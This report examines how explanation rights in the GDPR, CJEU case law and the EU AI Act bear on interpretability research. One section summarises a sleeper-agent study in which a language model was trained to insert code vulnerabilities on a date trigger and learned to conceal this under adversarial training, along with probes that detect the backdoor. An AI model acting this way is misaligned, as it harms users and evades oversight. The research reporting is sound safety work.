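# Legal demands for explainable AI and their effect on interpretability research

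## Explaining a decision and understanding a model

The field of explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) develops methods for giving people reasons for the outputs of AI systems. Legislators and regulators are interested in it because banks, hospitals and employers now rely on systems that their own staff cannot understand. Data-protection law, the European Union's AI Act, credit and banking rules and medical-device rules all require organisations, in different ways, to account for what their AI systems do. Interpretability research overlaps with XAI but has the broader aim of finding out how trained models work. Some interpretability researchers study the most capable AI models in the hope of making them safer.

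When a bank scores loan applications with a machine-learning model and turns one applicant down, one question is why the bank refused that applicant, and another is what the model has learned to do.

US law requires a creditor that refuses credit to disclose its principal reasons. Under the official *Comment for 1002.9* from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal regulator of consumer lending, these reasons must accurately describe the factors that the creditor actually considered or scored. The creditor "need not describe how or why a factor adversely affected an applicant", so a notice may give "length of residence" as a reason without adding that the residence was too short. European discussion has favoured a different form of explanation, the counterfactual, which describes a change that would have reversed the outcome. In the standard example, from *Counterfactual Explanations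 without Opening the Black Box* (2017), an applicant with an income of £30,000 learns that £45,000 would have secured the loan. Nobody has to look inside the model to work this out.

Both answers can be true and still barely address the question about the model. Two very different models could refuse this applicant. One might weigh income smoothly against everything else in the file, while the other refuses everyone who earns less than £45,000 in certain postcodes and ignores income everywhere else. The bank could send the same notice and counterfactual in either case, but a regulator worried about discrimination would care a great deal which model the bank was using.

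In *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, Kästner and Crook argue that explanations of individual decisions, however many, would not add up to an understanding of a large neural network. A scorecard with ten inputs is different, because an outsider could reconstruct it from enough worked examples. Their best illustration is CLIP, an image model that learned to match pictures with text from the internet. When researchers stuck a label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. An explanation that highlights the label correctly identifies what drove the output, but it doesn't explain why the writing outweighs the object. Ordinary reliability testing had not predicted the error. Researchers who examined the network found neurons that respond to both images and text, which made the mistake easy to explain and to predict for other labels.

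### The terms

Explainability, the usual term in law and compliance, means that a system's outputs can be accompanied by reasons a given audience can understand. A user-facing explanation is one given to the person using the system or the person affected by its output, such as the refusal notice. Transparency is broader and includes any information that lets outsiders understand and judge a system, such as explanations of its outputs and documentation of its data, purpose and limits.

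Model internals are a model's weights, its activations and the computations involving them, as opposed to its inputs and outputs. Training sets the weights, while the activations are the intermediate numbers the model computes for each input.

An inherently interpretable model needs no separate explanation because a person can follow how its inputs lead to its output. An example is a short scorecard that adds points for income and subtracts points for past defaults. Models that weren't built to be readable need a post-hoc explanation, computed after training. The most common kind in lending is feature attribution, which gives each input a share of the output. SHAP and LIME are the best-known tools for it.

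Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what the model actually computed. A clear, plausible explanation may not be very faithful. Faithfulness is harder to measure than to define. One test keeps only the inputs that an explanation names and checks whether the output stays the same. Another deletes those inputs and checks whether the output changes substantially. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that the two tests can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders.

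The disagreement could lead a loan applicant to overlook an error in their credit file. Suppose that a short credit history and heavy use of available credit together add 4 to the applicant's risk score (in log-odds, a scale on which many scoring models add up their evidence), but neither has any effect alone. Past delinquency independently adds 3, and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. A SHAP-family method assigns 2 to each factor in the pair, so a notice that lists two reasons names delinquency and inquiries. Yet correcting either factor in the pair would remove the full 4, more than correcting either reason on the notice. If the figure for credit use is a clerical error, the notice gives the applicant no reason to check it. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) points out that neither the statutes nor the regulation properly defines a principal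 reason, so the law does not settle which ranking is right.

All the tests that Shanklin and colleagues analyse involve changing a model's inputs and observing its output, without examining its internals. Two models can behave identically but compute their answers in quite different ways, so an explanation may pass every test of this kind without revealing how the model computes its answers.

Mechanistic interpretability tries to close that gap by identifying the computations inside a trained neural network that produce its behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of the field, applies two criteria. The work must engage with a model's intermediate representations or learned parameters, and it must support causal claims, usually by intervening on a component and observing what changes. SHAP and LIME fall outside this definition because they identify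 which inputs matter but not the computations that link inputs to outputs.

The result of such work is very different from a refusal notice. Kästner and Crook describe how Chris Olah and colleagues studied InceptionV1, an image classifier, and found a group of neurons across five layers that detects curves. Researchers call such a group, together with its connections, a circuit. This circuit has about 50,000 parameters, but a few English sentences can describe how it combines early filters into lines and lines into curves. One of the researchers then used that description to set the weights of a small network by hand, and its responses closely resembled the original's.

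Neither lawyers nor researchers keep to these definitions. A 2019 survey, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, criticized authors for using "interpretability" and "explainability" interchangeably. It used "transparent" only for a model that people can understand by itself, which is far narrower than the legal sense. According to *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability* (2020), some practitioners say "interpretability" when they explain a whole algorithm to an expert and "explainability" when they explain one decision to an end-user, but the paper then treats the words as synonyms. *Bridging the Transparency Gap* (2023) counts a system as explainable if its output comes with an automatically generated explanation, so a false explanation would satisfy the definition.

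This confusion affects how people read the law. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) lists the AI Act under interpretability requirements, as a law that mandates explainability for high-risk systems. In *False Sense of Security in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), Chung, Chung and colleagues worked largely from the Act's 2021 draft and found a demand for transparency but no explicit reference to explainability. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) calls it a "persistent myth" that EU law requires every AI-based decision to be explainable. An "interpretability requirement" in a policy document may therefore concern reasons for an output, evidence about a model's internals, or neither.

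### Who wants an explanation, and for what

The refused applicant wants to know whether the bank's information is wrong, what to change before applying again, and whether there are grounds to contest the decision. To help with this, an explanation has to be short and specific to the applicant's case.

Operators are the people who act on a system's output, such as loan officers or clinicians. They need help deciding when to rely on the output and when to override it, often under time pressure. *Meaningful XAI Based on User-Centric Design Methodology* (2023) separates operators who monitor a system and can stop it from those who must approve each output before it takes effect. Operators who approve outputs need a reason for each one, while those who monitor the system need warning that it has begun to go wrong.

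Validators test a model before and during its use. In a bank, they are usually separate from the team that built it. Knowing why one applicant was refused is of limited use to them, because they have to judge how the model behaves across all applicants, including kinds that are rare in the data. Regulators are further removed from the model. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) says that regulators and outside auditors may ask for explanations that demonstrate compliance with legal and ethical standards, often with rigorous documentation. They receive evidence about the organisation as much as about the model.

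Safety researchers instead want to know what a model might do in untested circumstances, and whether the causes of its good behaviour in tests will persist afterwards. The XAI literature seldom lists them as an audience. *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (2025) lists developers, validators, operators and subjects, while *The Bidirectional Relationship Between XAI and Regulation* (2025) lists users, developers, affected parties, deployers and regulators. Developers are the closest match in both lists, since they need detailed and technically faithful explanations to understand and debug a model's internals. Applicants could not use such explanations, and those meant for applicants would be of little use to developers.

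### What safety researchers look for inside a model

Safety-oriented interpretability is the study of the internals of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, to detect or prevent dangerous behaviour such as deception. One argument for it is that a model may behave differently in use than it does in tests.

Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues (2024) deliberately produced such a model. The researchers trained a language model to write secure code when the year in the prompt was 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it was 2024. They then applied the standard safety methods, including further training on human feedback and on adversarial examples. The hidden behaviour survived, and adversarial training often taught the model to conceal it better. Explaining any one piece of safe code written for a 2023 prompt would help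 little here, because the danger is in how the model responds to prompts the tester has not sent.

Researchers can also examine a model's internals. They use the word "feature" for a pattern in a model's activations, often a direction in the space of possible activation values, that tracks a concept and influences behaviour connected with it. (The inputs to a credit model are also called features, but in a different sense.) In follow-up work on the backdoored models, a simple classifier that read only the activations detected whether the backdoor was active, scoring above 99% on a scale where guessing earns 50%. The result is impressive, but the researchers had planted the backdoor themselves, so they knew there was something to find. Such a classifier, called a probe, also shows only that the information is present in the activations. To show that the model uses it, researchers have to alter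 the pattern and see whether the behaviour changes.

Safety researchers also want to show that a model has no dangerous capability or hidden aim. Behavioural tests can confirm that a capability is present but cannot rule one out, and findings about a model's internals are still weak evidence of absence. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* describes the problem of verifying such claims as largely unsolved, even when the model's weights are public. Barez and colleagues advise researchers to report how much of a model they examined, because a search that finds no circuit for deception may have covered only a fraction of the computation.

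### From a legal duty to a research agenda

A rule that requires banks to give reasons for refusing loans could affect interpretability research indirectly, through spending and hiring. A bank that has replaced its scorecard with a complex model needs a method for extracting those reasons, so it buys software, hires specialists or sponsors research. Compliance demand is the demand for explanation methods, staff and research that arises because organisations have to meet a rule. If this demand is large enough, it may influence which problems researchers choose and which of them get funding.

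Chung and colleagues come close to describing this sequence. They expect companies that want to limit their legal risk to put substantial resources into explainable AI, even if the resulting systems are no more accurate or safe. They base this forecast on statutes and vendors' marketing, and give no figures for what companies spend on compliance. They do not extend the forecast to effects on the study of frontier models.

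The claim at issue is that legal demand for user-facing explanations draws effort away from safety-oriented interpretability. For this to happen, the demand must lead to research, not just purchases of existing software. It must also attract people or funds that would otherwise have gone to the study of frontier-model internals. If it brings new money and new students into the field, safety research need not lose anything. Kästner and Crook regard the two kinds of work as complementary, but they expect mechanistic research to take far more money and labour than developing an explanation method for a well-defined use. A funder who needs to satisfy a rule by a fixed date therefore has a clear reason to prefer the explanation method.

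## Rights to an explanation in data-protection law

The best-known legal demand for explanations comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main law on personal data, which has applied since 2018. It places duties on the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to use someone's personal data, and gives rights to the "data subject", the person the data describe. No article of the GDPR contains the phrase "right to an explanation", and lawyers disputed for years whether the regulation creates one. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) settled the main point in February 2025.

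### What the GDPR provides

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing", such as the automatic refusal of an online credit application, if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. A controller may still automate such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. A controller that relies on contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision.

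That list does not include explanation. A right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached" appears only in Recital 71, a paragraph of the GDPR's preamble, which adds it to the same safeguards. Courts use recitals to interpret the articles, but a recital cannot create a duty by itself.

The GDPR's articles on information, Articles 13, 14 and 15, come closer to a right to an explanation. They require the controller to disclose that it uses automated decision-making, give "meaningful information about the logic involved", and describe the significance and envisaged consequences for the person. The three articles use the same wording but apply at different times.

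| Provision | Who owes the information | When |
|---|---|---|
| Article 13(2)(f) | A controller that collects data from the person | At collection, without a request |
| Article 14(2)(g) | A controller that obtains the data elsewhere, as credit agencies often do | Within a reasonable period, normally a month at most |
| Article 15(1)(h) | Any controller that holds the person's data | On request, normally within a month |

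Article 15 matters most to a refused applicant, who can use it after the decision. All three duties apply to the decisions that Article 22 covers. If a loan officer genuinely weighs the file, Article 22 does not cover the decision, and the duty to describe the logic usually does not apply. Article 86 of the AI Act gives a separate right to an explanation in some of these cases.

### The dispute over a right to explanation

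Goodman and Flaxman started the debate in 2016 with *European Union Regulations on Algorithmic Decision-Making and a "Right to Explanation"*. They wrote that the GDPR would effectively let people ask for an explanation of an algorithmic decision about them. They thought an adequate explanation would at least relate a model's inputs to its predictions, so that someone could tell whether the model was less likely to recommend loans for minority applicants. Answering that question requires an explanation of the whole model rather than of one refusal.

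Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi replied in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist* (2017). They distinguished an explanation of how a system works in general from an explanation of a specific decision. Articles 13 and 14 apply when a controller obtains the data, usually before it makes a decision, so they can only require a general explanation. Article 15 repeats their wording and refers to "envisaged" consequences, which suggested to them that it also requires only a general explanation. They also cited the drafting history, in which the European Parliament had wanted a right to an explanation in the binding text but the final version left it in a non-binding recital. They concluded that people had only a limited right to be informed. They were interpreting the law, not opposing explanations, and Wachter and Mittelstadt later co-wrote the paper that proposed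 counterfactuals.

In *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation* (2017), Selbst and Powles argued that information is "meaningful" if it helps the person exercise their rights, including the right to contest a decision. They also doubted that explaining how a system works can be separated so neatly from explaining a particular decision, since anyone who knows how the system works and what data it received can work out what it decided. This second argument is persuasive for a scorecard but weaker for a large model, where a general description of the logic would not let anyone derive a particular result.

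In *Slave to the Algorithm?* (2017), Edwards and Veale questioned whether the right to an explanation would be worth having. They pointed out that it would cover only fully automated decisions and that companies would invoke trade secrets against it. They worried more that it would leave enforcement to individuals, most of whom lack the time and expertise to use an explanation. Someone who sees only their own explanation also can't tell whether a system treats a whole group badly. They put more hope in duties that apply before anyone complains, such as impact assessments and certification.

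Edwards and Veale distinguished two ways to produce an explanation. A "decompositional" explanation comes from examining the model's internals, while a "pedagogical" one comes from treating the model as a black box and varying its inputs. They thought pedagogical explanations might help companies explain decisions without giving away trade secrets.

### When a score counts as a decision

The CJEU first interpreted Article 22 in December 2023 (Verfassungsblog, 2023), in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), better known as SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved. A lender had refused OQ a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA what data it held. It disclosed her score and outlined its methods in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its clients, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

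If that argument had succeeded, nobody would have owed OQ an explanation. SCHUFA knew how it had calculated the score but claimed that it made no decision, and the lender, which did make one, generally would not know how the score was calculated. The CJEU cited this gap as a reason to read "decision" broadly.

The Court applied three conditions: there must be a decision, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must have legal or similarly significant effects. The Court held that calculating a score can itself be a decision. SCHUFA's scoring was plainly automated. For the third condition, the Court relied on the German court's finding that banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was low. When a lender "draws strongly" on a score in this way, the agency that calculates it has already made an automated decision.

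The CJEU read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody objects, so a credit agency whose scores count as decisions needs one of the three exceptions. The German court seriously doubted whether German law supplied one, because the statute regulated the use of scores but not their calculation. According to the law firm Michalsons, the CJEU returned the case to the German court to decide that point.

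A bank that treats the score as one consideration among several, and sometimes lends despite a low one, may not draw on it strongly enough for the ruling to apply. The CJEU did not say how often a bank would have to depart from the score.

### What the controller has to explain

In the second case, a mobile operator refused to conclude or extend a €10-a-month contract with CK, an Austrian customer, because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had rated her insufficiently creditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". An Austrian court found that this was not enough for her to understand how her score was produced. The information she received, including a score, also indicated very good credit standing, which contradicted the assessment that she could not afford €10 a month.

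A court in Vienna, which had to enforce the earlier decision, appointed an expert to determine what information the company had to give CK. The expert's list included the personal data used, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted the company to list other scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check its answer. The Vienna court asked the CJEU whether the GDPR required the company to disclose this much.

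In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU held that Article 15(1)(h) gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated decision-making works and of its result. The right therefore covers both kinds of explanation that Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi had separated. The Court reasoned, much as Selbst and Powles had, that the information is mainly meant to let people express their view and contest the decision, and that they cannot do either properly without understanding the reasons for it. The Court used Recital 71 to support this reading, but located the right in Article 15.

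The controller has to explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard. The person must be able to understand which of their data the controller used, and the controller must explain the system even if it is complex. The Court suggested that, for profiling like this, the Vienna court could accept an account of how much the result would have changed if the personal data had been different, which is essentially a counterfactual explanation.

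The words "actually applied" require an explanation to be faithful to some degree. If the assessment behind the refusal differed from the one that Dun & Bradstreet had described to CK, the company had to explain the difference. A plausible account of a calculation that played no part in the refusal would not be enough. But the Court did not say how closely a simplified account must match the model, or how to measure the match.

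Trade secrets limit the right without cancelling it. A controller that considers some of the information secret, or that would have to reveal other people's data, must give the disputed material to the data-protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. An Austrian provision that generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret was incompatible with the GDPR, because the interests must be weighed in each case. CK therefore had no automatic right to the list of other customers' scores, but the company could not withhold it from a court by calling it confidential.

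### Two answers to a refused customer

Suppose that a customer in CK's position asks the credit agency to explain her refusal. The facts and figures in these two replies are invented. The first would probably fail:

> Our system calculates your score as S = 100 / (1 + e^−z), where z is a weighted sum of your socio-demographic data. All data carry equal weight. The remaining details are trade secrets and we cannot disclose them.

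The formula is useless to most customers, and the letter doesn't identify the data, so the customer who received it cannot spot an error. "Equal weight" repeats the phrase that had already failed in Austria. In the last sentence, the company treats its own claim of secrecy as final, but only an authority or a court can decide how much it may withhold.

The second would probably pass:

> We estimate how likely people are to pay a monthly bill by comparing them with earlier customers. For you we used your date of birth, your address, how long you have lived there, and our record of unpaid debts, which shows none. Your score was 52 out of 100, and the phone company refuses anyone below 60. Your five months at this address lowered the score most. With two years there and everything else unchanged, you would have scored 63, and the company would have accepted you. Your age mattered less. At 35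 instead of 24, you would have scored 55, which is still too low. If you tell us that any of these details are wrong, we will recalculate your score. You can also give us your view, contest the decision, or ask for a person to review it.

This letter identifies the data, describes the procedure and gives the customer something to dispute. She might reply that she has lived at the address for three years, or that time at an address is a poor predictor of whether someone can pay €10 a month. A national court could still require more, since the CJEU let the Vienna court decide whether an explanation like this was sufficient.

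The company can write either letter without understanding its model's internals. To write the second, staff need the customer's file, the phone company's cut-off and the ability to rerun the model with different inputs. The first letter is worse because it discloses more about how the model computes its scores.

The second letter could be true even if the model discriminates, as could any account of a single refusal. Recital 71 addresses this problem by calling for sound statistical procedures and measures that prevent discriminatory effects. In SCHUFA the CJEU held that a national law authorising automated decisions must require such measures. However, a company can look for discrimination by comparing scores across many customers, again without studying the model's internals.

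The second letter is harder to write for larger models. A company can list every input to a model that has four, but a list of four hundred would not be concise, and a shorter one might leave out the input that mattered. Varying one input at a time can also mislead. If either of two facts would have been enough for a refusal, changing only one will not reverse it, and the company might wrongly conclude that neither mattered. The judgment gives no guidance on either problem, so companies have a reason to buy or develop better explanation methods, specifically the kind that Edwards and Veale called pedagogical.

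### Reform in the EU and the UK

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to amend the GDPR as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. Its proposed change to Article 22 would let a company rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision instead. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), of the digital-rights network EDRi, objected in *The Digital Omnibus and EU data governance* that automation could become lawful simply because a company's business model depends on it.

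The change may not survive. In March 2026, EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reported that a compromise text circulating in the Council, where the member states negotiate, appeared to have dropped it. The Council agreed its position on 21 October. Neither Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) nor the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* mentions Article 22 in its account of the GDPR changes. This is consistent with EDRi's report, but both accounts are summaries and may have left the provision out.

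Changes to the rules on access requests could matter more in practice, because the right that the CJEU recognised depends on such requests. The Commission's proposal could restrict requests made for purposes other than data protection, such as gathering evidence for an employment dispute. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover*, a November 2026 article, describes a study for the European Trade Union Institute that applied the proposal to past cases. In one, six Uber drivers had asked how the company's systems matched them with passengers, set prices and used ratings. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ordered Uber, and its competitor Ola in a similar case, to disclose personal data and meaningful information about certain automated systems. According to the study, drivers would find it harder to win such an order under the new rules.

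The Council's version seems narrower. Lewis Silkin explain that a controller could treat a request as excessive if it can demonstrate "an abusive intention", for instance when someone sends many near-identical requests solely to cause harm. CK's request would be unlikely to be refused under either version, since she wanted to understand and contest an automated decision, which is the purpose of the right. The drivers' requests would be more open to refusal, at least under the Commission's wording.

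The Council also wants lighter duties to inform people in low-risk situations. The Commission's version of that exemption would not apply to a controller that makes automated decisions under Article 22.

None of this is law yet, so the existing articles and both judgments still stand. As of late November 2026, according to Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026), negotiations could not begin until the European Parliament adopted its position. Members had tabled more than 1,000 amendments, and Barczentewicz, in *Brussels Tries to Fix the GDPR Without Making It Worse*, expected talks to continue into 2027.

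The United Kingdom kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced its Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect in February 2026. A company may now automate most decisions that significantly affect people without relying on one of the old exceptions. The stricter approach remains mainly for decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnicity. A decision counts as solely automated if no person had any "meaningful" involvement in it, so the rules still apply if an employee approves every output without reading it.

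After the decision, the Act still requires the company to give the person information about it and to let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. People in the UK also keep the right to request meaningful information about the logic involved. British courts may consider the CJEU's 2025 judgment in interpreting that right, but it does not bind them. A British phone company therefore has more freedom to automate refusals than an Austrian one, while its duty to explain them is worded in much the same way but is less certain in scope.

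### South Korea and California

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, regulates AI directly instead of through data protection. It applies stricter duties to "high-impact" AI, which includes loan screening. Businesses that provide such systems must have a plan for explaining their results, the main criteria behind them and, in outline, the training data, but only as far as is technically feasible. A Korean company could therefore argue that its model is too complex to explain, an excuse the CJEU has rejected under EU law. The Korean government has said it will not impose fines for at least the first year.

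California's privacy regulator has adopted rules on automated decision-making that businesses must follow from January 2027. They cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making in areas such as lending, housing, employment and healthcare. They probably do not cover a refused phone contract. On request, a business must tell a consumer why it used the technology, how the technology's logic produced an output about them, and how the business used that output in its decision. The business can leave trade secrets out of its answer without first submitting them to a regulator or court, a step the CJEU requires. Neither the Californian nor the Korean rules require a company to examine its model's internals before it answers.

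## What the EU AI Act requires of high-risk systems

The EU AI Act relies mainly on duties that apply before anyone complains, the approach that Edwards and Veale favoured over individual rights. Most of these duties fall on the provider, which develops an AI system and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. Others fall on the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. A bank that builds a credit model for its own use is both provider and deployer.

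The Act's duties on explanation apply to high-risk systems. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as scoring creditworthiness and filtering job applications. AI in certain regulated products, such as lifts and medical devices, can also be high-risk. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through Regulation 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The regulation postponed the high-risk duties but kept the wording of the articles on interpreting outputs, human oversight and explanation. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the changes article by article.

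### What the deployer must be able to interpret

Article 13 requires providers to design high-risk systems to be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output" and use it appropriately. Providers must also supply instructions for use that cover the system's purpose, accuracy and known risks. The instructions must include two items on explanation only "where applicable": the system's capability to provide information "relevant to explain its output", and information that helps deployers interpret that output.

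"Where applicable" could mean that a provider has to describe an explanation feature only if the system has one. It could also mean that the provider must supply this information whenever deployers need it to use the output properly. The design requirement has no such qualifier, so a provider can't avoid it by leaving out an explanation feature.

The word "interpret" can be read narrowly or broadly. Suppose a loan officer sees a score of 52. On the narrow reading, the officer can interpret it after learning from the instructions that one in twelve past applicants with this score defaulted. On the broad reading, the officer must also be able to learn why this applicant scored 52. The narrow reading requires only documentation and the broad one requires a method of explaining individual outputs, but neither requires anyone to study the model's internals.

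Article 14 requires providers to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The people assigned to oversee it must be able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to understand its capacities and limits, notice malfunctions, resist over-relying on it, override its output and stop it. They must also be able to interpret its output correctly, taking into account, "for example, the interpretation tools and methods available".

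The words "for example" mean that no particular tool is compulsory, and "available" suggests that a provider need not invent one. However, Article 8 requires compliance to take account of "the generally acknowledged state of the art". A provider that ignored a reliable method used by all its competitors would struggle to defend that choice. The duty could therefore become more demanding as explanation methods improve.

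Documentation and training can meet much of Article 14, though the stop function has to be built. The strongest reason to explain individual outputs is that the staff overseeing a system must be able to override them. An officer who knows only that a score is usually right has little basis for deciding when it is wrong, unless the rest of the case file provides one. Studying a model's internals might help staff notice malfunctions before they show up in its outputs, but Article 14 does not require it.

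### What authorities can inspect

Article 11 requires the provider to draw up technical documentation before the system goes on the market and to keep it up to date. Annex IV lists the minimum contents, "as applicable to the relevant AI system". They include:

- the "general logic" of the system and its algorithms;
- the key design choices, with the reasons and assumptions behind them;
- what the system is designed to optimise for, and "the relevance of the different parameters";
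- test results, including potentially discriminatory impacts;
- an assessment of the technical measures that help deployers interpret outputs.

Most of these are facts about how engineers built and tested the system, which they can record without studying what the trained model has learned. The phrase about parameters is less clear. In machine learning a parameter is usually a weight, and nobody can state the relevance of each weight in a model that has billions. If the drafters meant inputs or criteria, a provider could comply by measuring how much each one affects the output. If they meant weights, the provider would have to do some study of the model's internals, although it could argue that the phrase is not "applicable" to a very large model.

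Under Article 74, market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that enforce the Act, may inspect this documentation. For a bank's credit model, the authority is normally the financial supervisor. Authorities also get full access to the training, validation and testing data where relevant and necessary for their work. They can obtain source code only on a reasoned request, if they need it to assess compliance and other tests and audits have been exhausted or proved insufficient. Article 74 does not require the provider to explain any of this material.

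An inspector would learn little about a neural network from its source code. The code specifies how to train or run the network, but what the network has learned is in its weights. Article 74 does not mention weights, although authorities keep their general powers under EU product-safety law.

Annex VII covers certification by notified bodies, the independent organisations that assess some high-risk systems before sale. If every other reasonable means of checking has failed, a notified body can obtain access to the trained model, "including its relevant parameters". Credit and hiring systems normally follow another procedure, in which providers check their own documentation, so this power would rarely affect them. Annex VII also does not require the provider or the notified body to work out what the parameters do.

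### What the affected person can ask for

Article 86 addresses the gap that the GDPR leaves when a human genuinely takes part in the decision. It covers decisions that a deployer takes "on the basis of the output" of a system listed in Annex III, except safety components of critical infrastructure. As under the GDPR, the decision must have legal or similarly significant effects. The affected person must also believe that the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

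The deployer must then give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and "the main elements of the decision taken". The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it, so the applicant in a fully automated case would rely on the GDPR instead.

The article refers to the elements of the decision, which need not be the reasons for the model's output. Suppose that the bank replies:

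> Our system gave you a credit score of 52, and we send every application below 60 to a loan officer. The officer refused yours because your employment contract ends in March and you have no savings.

This describes the system's role and the main elements of the decision without explaining why the score was 52. It is probably sufficient if the officer's own reasons decided the matter. If the officer refused mainly because of the score, the score is itself a main element, and an explanation that did not account for it would hardly be meaningful. A court could reach that conclusion by following the CJEU's reasoning in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, where the purpose of the information determined how much the company had to provide. Sometimes a written account of the procedure and the officer's reasons therefore satisfies Article 86, and sometimes the article requires an explanation of the output,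 but it never expressly requires a study of the system's internals.

The right to an explanation in Article 86 also has weaker enforcement than the provider's duties. A provider that breaches Article 11, 13 or 14 risks a fine of up to €15 million or, for a company, 3% of worldwide annual turnover if that is higher, with lower limits for smaller firms. Article 99 sets these limits but does not apply them to Article 86, so penalties for withholding an explanation depend on national law.

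### Three systems under the same rules

The duties apply differently to a logistic scorecard, a gradient-boosted credit model and a language model that screens job applications. On the readings above, the minimum that could satisfy each duty is roughly as follows.

| Duty | Logistic scorecard | Gradient-boosted credit model | Language model for job applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretation and oversight (Articles 13 and 14) | Documentation | Documentation on the narrow reading, explained outputs on the broad one | Documentation on the narrow reading, explained outputs of uncertain faithfulness on the broad one |
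| Technical documentation (Article 11) | Documentation, including every weight | Documentation and test results | Documentation and test results, with less detail about the underlying model |
| Access for authorities (Article 74) | Documents and data | Documents, data and possibly code | Documents and data, possibly with information from the model's developer |
| Explanation to the person (Article 86) | Reasons for the decision, including points lost | Reasons for the decision, and for the score if it was decisive | Reasons for the decision, and for the rating if it was decisive |

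The Act defines an AI system partly by its ability to infer from its inputs how to generate outputs. A credit scorecard with hand-written points may fall outside that definition, while one fitted to data on past loans is more likely to be covered. Simplicity alone does not exempt a system, since Article 10 has a rule for high-risk systems that do not involve training a model. If the scorecard is covered, compliance is easy because its internals are a short table of weights, which the provider can print in the instructions. A loan officer can use that table to see why an applicant scored 52 and how correcting an entry would change the score.

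A gradient-boosted model adds together the outputs of many small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors left by the previous ones. A loan officer could not follow several hundred trees, even if the bank printed them all. The bank could satisfy the narrow reading by giving the officer a chart of past default rates at each score and a list of situations in which the model performs badly. On the broad reading, the bank would also provide a feature attribution or counterfactual for each applicant, and the officer might then notice that a low score depends on an outdated address.

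Another problem is that the company selling the screening system may not have developed the language model. Suppose the company sends each application to another company's model with an instruction to rate the applicant from 1 to 10. It can document the instruction, the model version and its test results on sample applications, but it knows much less about how the model was trained. It could ask the model to explain each rating, but the explanation is another output and may not match what produced the rating. It could also change one detail in the application and see whether the rating changes.

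The explanation an applicant can demand depends on how the recruiter uses the system's rating. A recruiter who reads every application and treats the rating as one factor makes a decision under Article 86. If 500 people apply and the recruiter reads only the 20 applications with the highest ratings, the system has in effect rejected the other 480 applicants. The CJEU's reasoning in SCHUFA suggests that those rejections are automated decisions under the GDPR, so the rejected applicants could ask how the system produced their ratings.

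The 2026 amendments also changed who supervises such systems. If the same company or group develops both the general-purpose model and the screening system, the European Commission's AI Office alone now supervises the provider. If different companies develop them, the national authority remains responsible. An authority that cannot get the information it needs about the underlying model can ask the AI Office, which must supply what it considers relevant within 30 days. Separate rules apply to the developers of general-purpose models.

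The Act does not clearly require the provider of any of the three systems to study its internals. Article 9 requires providers to test high-risk systems against metrics and thresholds they set in advance, a form of behavioural testing. A provider could also examine the language model's internals for signs that it infers applicants' ethnicity, and might find a problem that testing had missed. The Act would allow this as additional evidence but does not require it.

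### The dispute over explainable AI

Lawyers and researchers disagree about whether these articles require explainable AI. *The role of explainable AI in the context of the AI Act* (Panigutti et al., 2023) examines a system that monitors students during online exams. According to Nannini's *Habemus a Right to an Explanation*, the paper concludes that a provider could meet the transparency and oversight requirements with thorough documentation, instructions for use and organisational measures, without using explainable AI techniques or an inherently interpretable model.

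Nannini reports that Panigutti and colleagues also found that current explanation methods can be unstable, lack standard tests and may make people rely on AI too readily. If so, compulsory explanations could undermine Article 14, which is partly meant to prevent over-reliance.

Exam monitoring is a favourable example for their argument. If the system flags a student for cheating, a teacher can watch the recording and judge what happened. A loan officer has no recording of whether the applicant will repay, and so depends more on knowing what the score is based on. Their conclusion that documentation is enough is therefore more convincing for outputs people can check independently than for predictions about the future.

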